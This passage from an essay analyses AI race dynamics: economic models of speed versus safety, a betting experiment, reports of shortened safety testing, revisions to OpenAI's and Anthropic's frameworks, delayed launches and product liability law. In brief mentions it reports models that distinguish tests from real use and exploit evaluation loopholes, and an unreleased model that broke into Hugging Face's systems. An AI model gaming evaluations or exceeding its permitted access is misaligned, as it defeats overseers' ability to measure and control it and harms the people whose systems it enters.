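The risk of disaster is 1 − q. With enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces it to zero. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk in this example rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

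Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% at μ = 5. At μ = 5, skill matters so much that only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for any real company. The model also describes a single contest with one prize, which fits a race for a decisive breakthrough much better than a market where the pharmacy can change its assistant next year. And e = 1 is an extreme assumption for a business, because a company that comes second in the market for email assistants may still make money, but not after a disaster that ruins everyone.

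### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, rather than choosing a safety level. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the work, which makes the firm less likely to be first.

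As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. This makes the race faster and AGI more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

Racing can be a firm's best option even when it expects a net loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 200 to the winner and every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe. One firm working alone would be careful and face a 35% risk of catastrophe, so it expects 0.65 × 200 − 0.35 × 300 = 25. When two firms race, the risk rises to 50% and each is equally likely to win, so each expects 0.5 × 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 300 = −100. A firm that drops out can't win but still faces a 35% risk from its rival's work, so it expects −105, slightly worse than staying in. Both would be better off if neither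 had started, but then either could expect to gain 25 by starting alone.

Commitments can help in this model. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm convincingly commits to working more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. By contrast, in the two-firm example at s = 0.2, a firm that promised to test would only give its rival 70. The results differ because launching early in the example gains a firm 30 whatever its rival does, whereas in the budget model a firm has less reason to spend on speed when its rival is slower.

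Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because each firm has enough for safety work as well as speed. Past the critical number of firms, more resources raise the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. This result depends on firms being short of resources, and it doesn't give the critical number for the real industry.

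### Choosing a release date

The models so far are about how carefully firms build, but two others from 2026 are about when firms release their products, which is closer to the decision a product team faces.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two rival firms choosing when to release their products. A product improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and becomes less harmful as it improves. The first firm to release takes a share α of the market, and the other gets the rest. Neither firm pays for the harm its product causes. Waiting gives a firm a better product to sell but delays its income and risks letting the rival release first.

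In Qi's worked case the first firm takes 70% and future income loses about 10% of its value per unit of time. Quality runs from 0 to 100%, and harm is the square of the remaining shortfall. The formulas give these results:

| Who chooses the date | Release time | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with a rival | 0.38 | 32% | 0.47 |
| A firm with no rival | 2.40 | 91% | 0.008 |
| Someone weighing benefits and harm for society | 2.64 | 93% | 0.005 |

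If the unit is a year, competition brings the release forward from nearly two years and five months to under five months, and the product does about 57 times as much harm. More competitors make the problem worse. With a third firm, and the leader still taking 70%, the same formula puts the first release at about 0.17 years, or two months.

Qi marks the paper as preliminary, and one step in it looks wrong. It has both firms releasing at time 0.38, splitting the market and earning about 0.15 each. But if one firm waited until 2.40, it would earn about 0.21 from a 30% market share with a much better product. The formulas therefore support one early release followed by a later, safer one. That outcome is still bad for the first firm's customers, but it leaves society better off than two rushed products would.

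Choi and colleagues add uncertainty about whether the product is safe. In their model, each of two firms can release its product in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period while it has the market to itself. A firm that releases an unsafe product incurs a liability and then withdraws it. A firm that enters first with a safe product keeps more than half the market when the other arrives.

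Suppose the chance that a product is unsafe is 20%, the liability is 5, and tests reveal every fault. Releasing early, alone, earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period. Since testing would reveal everything, the two firms would jointly do best to wait. But an early firm that later keeps 80% of the market instead of 50% gains 0.3, provided both products are safe. What the firms do depends on how likely that is:

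- If the two products are so alike that they share any fault, both are safe 80% of the time. The lead is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, more than the loss of 0.2, so both firms release early.
- If their faults are independent, both are safe 64% of the time and the lead is worth 0.192. That doesn't justify going alone. But if the rival releases, the two share the market and the expected loss, which falls to 0.1 each, and joining in now pays. Either both wait or both rush.
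- If the faults are independent and the early firm keeps only 60%, the lead is worth 0.064 and both wait.

Choi and colleagues call the second case a race driven by "fear of missing out". It resembles the version of the two-firm example where each firm copies the other. The first case is a concern for an industry where many products rely on a few underlying models, because similar products make the race more likely and failures more widespread.

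The same paper also finds the opposite problem. When private tests are poor and the products are similar, a firm can learn more by watching what happens to its rival's customers. Each may then wait for the other to go first, so fewer release early than would maximise their joint profit. This isn't necessarily bad for everyone else, because the economists find that both firms should usually wait when an unsafe product would do great harm to society.

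They also point out that a company doesn't collect all the benefit of its product, because customers gain more than they pay. If a firm without rivals bears half the harm and collects half the benefit, the two errors cancel out and it will choose the right release date. The two-firm example leaves out this uncollected benefit, so it understates what society loses from delay. The Toulouse model has the opposite bias because it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which is impossible once a model's weights are published.

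### An experiment with 338 players

All these results rest on assumptions about how firms behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race played for money. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, the two players each chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points. Each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged about nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

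The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all her earnings from the race. Its probability was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a nine-round game, the expected earnings of two players who never vary their choice would be:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices in the experiment |
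|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

Players at the two higher levels chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though a pair that always chose it would lose most of its earnings. The study supports the race models less strongly than this result suggests.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance. They expected more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. About 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two, so the difference between 64% and 56% may partly reflect who took part.

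Their main findings come from exploring the data afterwards. The clearest is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if her opponent had just done so, which fits the models in which firms copy each other. There is weaker evidence for the finding in the title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being behind went with more Unsafe choices, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, being behind tended to go with slightly fewer Unsafe choices.

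The prize rule also encourages risk. Suppose one player chooses Safe for nine rounds and the other does the same except for a single Unsafe move. That move puts her half a step ahead, which wins her the entire prize. Even at the 90% level, her chance of a setback is only 10%, so she expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. In practice, few AI products would take a whole market by launching a week early.

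The most important limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show how much competition contributed to Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation, and they also note that the setback harmed only the player who took the risk. The experiment is better evidence of how careless behaviour spreads between rivals than of why it starts.

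### If customers prefer the safer product

The two-firm example assumes that a tested product released late gets only 20% of the market, but some customers might wait for it. If enough waited that the lone early firm got 58% instead of 80%, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.2, so a firm that paid for a fifth of the harm would gain nothing by rushing. If the early firm got less than 50%, testing would be more profitable even without any liability.

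This seems most likely when the customer also suffers the harm. A pharmacy that would be held responsible for a wrong prescription has good reason to wait for the tested assistant and to try it on old cases before buying. It has much less demand for protections it can't see, for the reason Anderson gave. Customers' demand for safety is weaker still when the victim is someone else. A user who wants to make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph will prefer the product without the safeguard, so competition for customers makes that kind of harm worse.

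### If one firm's accident hurts its rivals

A serious accident could bring new laws or public distrust for the whole industry. The risk of being hurt by a rival's accident doesn't give a firm more reason to test, though, because testing its own product can't reduce the damage from its rival's. Suppose that in the two-firm example each firm also loses an amount equal to 20% of the harm its rival causes. Profits become 46 each if both test, 30 each if both rush, 68 for a lone rusher and 8 for a lone tester. Rushing still pays 22 more than testing whatever the rival does, the same gap as before.

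The gain from an agreement has doubled, because testing together now beats rushing together by 16 instead of 8. Shared damage makes firms want to slow down together, but it doesn't make any of them slow down alone. This could be one reason why leading developers were warning about the speed of a race they were still running, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

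Firms can become more cautious when they compete repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety methods can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause when they are only slightly past the safe point, but race if they get too far beyond it. Constant racing can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

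*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, permanent racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high. Restraint is also harder to maintain when firms can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that firms were safer knowing less about each other. The results differ because Armstrong's model is a single race, in which a leader who sees a close rival cuts back on safety. In a continuing race, a firm will hold back only if it can check that its rival is doing the same. The continuing race seems closer to the situation of companies that release new models every few months.

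### If safety work also improves the product

In Qi's table, a firm with no rival waits until 2.40 to release its product, close to the best date for society, even though it pays nothing for harm. It waits because the same months of work make the product both better and safer, and it wants a better product to sell. When firms pay nothing for harm, almost all the damage comes from the fear of being second.

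When a firm has a rival, the improvement from testing helps only if it is large enough. Suppose that in the two-firm example at s = 0.2, testing makes a product worth 60% more to customers. If both firms test, each now earns 80 − 2 = 78, more than the 70 a firm would earn by rushing while the other tests. But if the rival rushes, a firm that tests earns 32 − 2 = 30, less than the 40 it would earn by rushing too, so each firm should again do whatever it expects the other to do.

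Whether safety and quality go together depends on the fault. An email assistant that sends files to the wrong Anna is both unsafe and annoying, and a company that fixes it will please its customers. Qi's assumption that a perfected model does no harm fits that case but not Claude Mythos 5, whose skill at finding software flaws makes it more useful to defenders and more dangerous in attackers' hands. A rival with a similar model and no safeguard classifiers could have launched sooner, with a product many customers would have preferred.

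## What the record shows about release speed and safety work

The race models show that a firm can gain by cutting safety work short, but not that AI companies have done so. The evidence on that varies widely in quality. Documents, such as a company's published rules or its share prospectus, show what it promised or disclosed. Named sources usually have an interest in the answer. Anonymous sources may have seen the work, but readers can't judge their motives. Some claims are only inferences, for instance from how often companies release models.

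### Reports of shorter tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before the model's launch that May. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for such tests from months to days. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. The Decoder also mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had "significantly shortened" its safety reviews since GPT-4, but it was repeating other people's reporting, so it isn't separate confirmation.

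The two newspaper reports agree, and OpenAI's tests probably did get shorter, but it's harder to say what the company lost as a result. A few days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It said experts would still do "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

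Automation can make a short test more thorough than a long manual one. If ten people each write and grade 100 test prompts a day, they finish 60,000 in 60 working days. A program that runs 100,000 a day passes that total on the first day.

Some safety evidence takes months to gather, no matter how much computing power a company has. Anthropic (2026) describes supporting a large laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Tests have also become less reliable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A week of testing may therefore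 give less assurance now than it did in 2024, even with many more prompts.

A company may also test less often for good reasons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led its teams to run frequent tests rather than more thorough ones.

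It is easier to verify that a safety document was late than that testing was rushed, because anyone can compare the release and publication dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. People were using the model before outsiders could examine the test results. But Google may have finished the tests before the release and been slow to write them up, so the delay doesn't show that it skipped any safety work.

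### The pace of releases in autumn 2026

NDTV, citing a count by the newspaper Nikkei, reported that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026. It said the main US developers launched 10 to 12 or more, including variants and updates. The combined total is nearly one release a day. Google had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

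The pace of releases is weak evidence about how long companies test their models. A company that launched two models a month would have about two weeks for each if it tested them one at a time, but companies can test several at once and start weeks before a launch. A smaller variant may also share most of its training with a model the company has already tested, and a count of launches doesn't show how many were late. The pace does suggest that a company has little time to study how people use one model before it launches the next.

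Experts nonetheless take the pressure seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity of 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments continued their existing practices. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

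With practical countermeasures, respondents' estimate for competition fell to between 5% and 10%. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs. The survey didn't measure whether any company had shortened a test.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The companies' own rules are better evidence, because they show what each company has allowed itself to do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field must have sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more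 protective than the other developer's.

These conditions still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 90% and still be far more protective than the rival, but it would let through ten times as many dangerous requests. It could argue that overall risk had hardly changed, because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions, with advice from an internal safety group.

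However, two companies with the same clause couldn't keep weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to. The public announcement would also let outsiders object. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure on its safeguards, but the company may never use it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for disinformation under the framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It didn't give competition as the reason, so the change is evidence that the framework narrowed, but not that competition caused it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment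 in any case, because it leaves the level of assurance OpenAI needs largely unsettled.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was still in use in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate framework for legal compliance, which left the older one as the foundation. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and the new version may or may not keep the competitor clause.

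### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in jasonmoon-dev, 2026). In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. A company that sells itself on safety has little to gain from admitting that its rivals made it give up a promise, although doing so shifts some of the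 blame to those rivals. These statements and the policy itself are the best evidence that competition has weakened a safety rule.

In the current version, in force since July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. The change weakened a rule about future models and doesn't show whether the safeguards on Anthropic's existing products got worse.

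Anthropic also had reasons that weren't directly about rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the protections it would eventually need might also be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, an impossible requirement would have meant a pause even if Anthropic had no competitors, although the pause would then have harmed it much less.

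thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Anthropic had always described the policy as one it would revise. Both can be true, since a promise that the company can revise whenever it becomes expensive was never very strong.

The new policy replaces the general promise to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do:

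| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
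| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The first two commitments apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Even for those models, the conditions will rarely be met. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual. The second commitment resembles the two-firm example in which each firm does best by copying its rival, and it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic has promised the least for the situation in the last row, which it gave as its reason for changing the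 policy.

Anthropic had narrowed a safeguard before, without mentioning competition. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its new security standard to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders, such as a highly skilled employee. It first applied the standard to a model that same month. Anthropic said that the dangers at this level mostly didn't depend on an insider stealing the model. The company may have made the change to clear the way for a launch, but that is only an inference from the timing.

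### Launches and training runs that companies delayed

Competition does not always stop a company from holding back a product it could sell. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, reports that Amodei later said on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

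The public couldn't use the model, so the restriction is not in dispute, but the size of the lost lead is Amodei's own estimate. Anthropic must have lost some business by holding the model back, though publicity about its hacking ability may have made up for part of that. The wait ended in June with the release of Fable 5, when Anthropic was still in such a hurry that it hid one of the model's safeguards from users.

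OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a shorter delay. In August 2026 the company found it couldn't rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating. According to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026), it released the model three days later, about a month after the pause began.

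The same month, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

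These measures came after a different, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the measures were part of a wider tightening and not only a response to the breach. Still, this serious accident gave OpenAI a reason to slow down that it lacked a month earlier, so its behaviour in August may be weak evidence of how it treats a launch when nothing has gone wrong.

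In a further pause in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 30 November, the company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI gave no figure for the cost. In the same statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, it defended commercial competition as a source of progress and choice and a protection against concentrated power.

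Anthropic announced its own delay that day, saying it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

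Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore believes that the company moved something, though it objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors, an admission that is more credible there than in an essay about responsibility.

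Delaying a training run by six weeks is a real sacrifice if rivals are close, since it uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in early November, so customers had new products to buy during the delay. Anthropic also spent part of the delay protecting the model's weights from theft, which it would want to do even if it cared only about profit, because a thief could be a competitor.

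Amodei has claimed more generally that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had little choice.

Public evidence about delays is also biased. Companies announce the delays that make them look responsible, and employees are more likely to talk to a reporter about a launch that felt rushed. To measure the effect of competition properly, outsiders would need the planned and actual dates of every launch and the tests each company added or dropped.

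### Safety measures that spread between companies

Competition can also push companies to copy one another's safety work. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and that some companies later added classifiers similar to its own for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They also report that several companies released models with additional safeguards that year, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

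Amodei has described one way that competition for recruits can encourage responsible practices. When someone chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi points out that recruits may praise a practice simply because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. This is Amodei's own account, but such competitive pressure in favour of safety is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce.

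Companies have also begun to let outsiders examine their work more closely. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

Counting these measures is much easier than showing that they prevent harm. Twelve published frameworks could reflect careful companies or only competent policy teams. Most risk management remains voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues. In a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

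Companies seem to keep the safety measures that burden them least. Anthropic says it could introduce its classifiers and related protections alone "at reasonable costs", and other companies copied some of them. A promise to stop training is a much greater burden when rivals keep going, and Anthropic made that promise conditional. This explanation is an inference from a few cases, but it fits the race models, in which firms cut the precautions that take the most time.

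### The case for releasing early

Companies can defend frequent releases without appealing to competition. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and argues that society can adapt better to a series of gradually improving models than to one sudden jump. Some problems become obvious only when many people use a product, as GPT-4o's flattery did. It is also better to discover problems while models are weak and do less damage.

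Suppose a company plans three models that share a hidden fault, which shows up only in use and would do 1 unit of harm in the weakest model, 10 in the next and 100 in the strongest. If the company releases the weakest model first, then finds and fixes the fault before releasing the others, the total harm is 1. If it releases only the strongest model, the harm is 100.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a similar case for safety rules. Risk management in older industries took decades to mature, and for AI, some of the evidence may not exist until dangerous systems do. He argues that companies should therefore publish rough commitments early, then test and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He thinks the realistic alternative to a vague early rule is usually no rule at all. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's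 president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's policy is a good test of this view. It has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revisions made it stronger, such as an April change that let the trust overseeing the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. But the February revision removed the promise to pause. Karnofsky suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their rules, but critics also need to check whether the revisions make the rules stronger or weaker.

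His argument supports releasing products early only by analogy. A company that publishes a bad safety rule can replace it the next month, and until then it may be no worse off than with no rule, but a bad product can hurt people in that time.

### Where releasing early is a safe way to learn

Learning from release works if the harm is small or reversible, if the company can see it, and if the company is able and willing to stop. These conditions hold for some products much better than for others:

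| Product | Can someone undo the harm? | Will the company notice? | Can the company stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts emails for the user to send | Usually, because the user can correct the draft | Often, through edits and complaints | Yes |
| Assistant that sends emails itself | Not once a message has gone | Often, but after the fact | Yes, by switching off sending |
| Chatbot that people talk to for months | Not always | Slowly, since users may like a harmful answer | Yes, but some users will object |
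| Image editor that posts in public | No, because others can copy the pictures | Quickly, if it watches the volume | Yes |
| Service that can help build cyberattacks | Rarely | Partly, because attackers hide their purpose | Yes, except for attacks already under way |
| Model with published weights | Depends on the use | Hardly, because others run it | No |

The drafting assistant is a good candidate for early release. The company could give it to 1% of users, study what they correct, and use that to decide whether an automatic send button would be safe. With the image editor, any harm from an early release would fall on the people in the photographs, who didn't agree to the experiment, so the company should find the obvious faults before launch.

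OpenAI accepts part of this reply in its own rules. Its framework prioritizes capabilities that could cause harm that would be severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning too fast to respond to or impossible to put right. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for such capabilities at the High level, and during development as well for those at the Critical level. A company can't rely on public use to reveal such harm, because by then it would be too late to prevent it.

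A company also learns little from releasing weaker models about abilities that only stronger ones have. Watching customers use Opus 4.8 for years wouldn't have shown Anthropic how attackers would use Mythos 5, which was far better at building attacks. In the example of the three models, a fault that exists only in the third does 100 units of harm however early the company released the others. A limited release is more useful here, because Anthropic could learn from what selected organisations did with Mythos Preview without giving it to everyone.

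Competition most affects a company's willingness to withdraw a faulty product. Doing so means taking away something customers already like, perhaps in the same week that a rival launches a replacement. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, it restored a version that was still too flattering because it didn't want to lose that version's better abilities.

A fast schedule can also keep a company from seeing a release's slower harms before it makes the next one. If a company replaces its model every six weeks and a harm takes three months to appear, it will have launched two more models before it learns what was wrong with the first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing the improvement of models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

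## Liability, law and coordination as counterweights to the race

Amodei wants the whole field to slow down because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Courts can change that incentive by making companies pay for the harm their products do. Legislators can require the same safety work of every company, so that none falls behind by doing it. Companies can also try to agree among themselves, but that may break competition law.

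### What a lawsuit costs a company

In the two-firm example, testing is profitable once a company pays for more than three-quarters of the harm its product causes. Lawsuits alone will rarely bring its share close to that. Suppose one injured person in ten sues, half of those who sue win, and each winner recovers her full loss. The company then pays for 5% of the harm. Courts would have to award 15 times the loss to raise its share to 75%, which is one economic argument for punitive damages. Delay further weakens the incentive to test, since a company can win its market this year and pay the judgment five years later.

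A lawsuit can hurt a company beyond the damages it pays, because the plaintiffs can read its internal records. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes a hypothetical consumer app that ships with its filters and warnings switched off because people used it less when they could see them. After a vulnerable user is seriously harmed, the plaintiffs show jurors the emails and A/B tests behind that choice and tell them, "They didn't have to design it this way." OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to trust its A/B test over its own testers would give a lawyer similar material.

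This could discourage companies from writing risks down. An engineer who records that the email assistant may send files to the wrong Anna gives a future plaintiff proof that the company knew. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that good records protect careful companies, and cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented governance could reduce a nuclear operator's liability. Whether a recorded risk helps the company or the plaintiff depends largely on whether the company then fixed the problem and recorded the fix.

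### Design defects and safer alternatives

A manufacturing defect is a mistake in one copy of a product, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is in the plan, so every copy has it. Many American courts use a test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

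California, where many of the chatbot cases are, gives plaintiffs two ways to establish that a product's design was defective. They can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and then the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Whether a safer alternative existed matters to that comparison.

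Suppose a company left out a safeguard that would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The safeguard would have prevented $4 million of expected harm, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. The cost should include what users would have lost, such as harmless answers the safeguard would have blocked. By the same economic reasoning, the cost shouldn't include customers lost to a faster rival, because the rival gains what the company loses.

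A company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are equally careless. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. This rule is useful in an AI race, where each firm may skip a test because the others do. It also means a voluntary standard, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk, can carry some legal weight as evidence of what a reasonable company does.

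Liability law doesn't always penalize a company for delaying a safer product. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, patients accused a drug company of holding back a safer HIV medicine to protect sales of an existing one, but they didn't claim that the existing drug was defective. California's Supreme Court refused to hold the company liable for the delay, according to Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate*. So a chatbot company won't be liable in California merely because its next model turned out safer; the plaintiff has to show what was wrong with the model it sold.

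### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after spending a lot of time talking to a chatbot on Character.AI's app. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders. She alleged that the app's design had contributed to his death.

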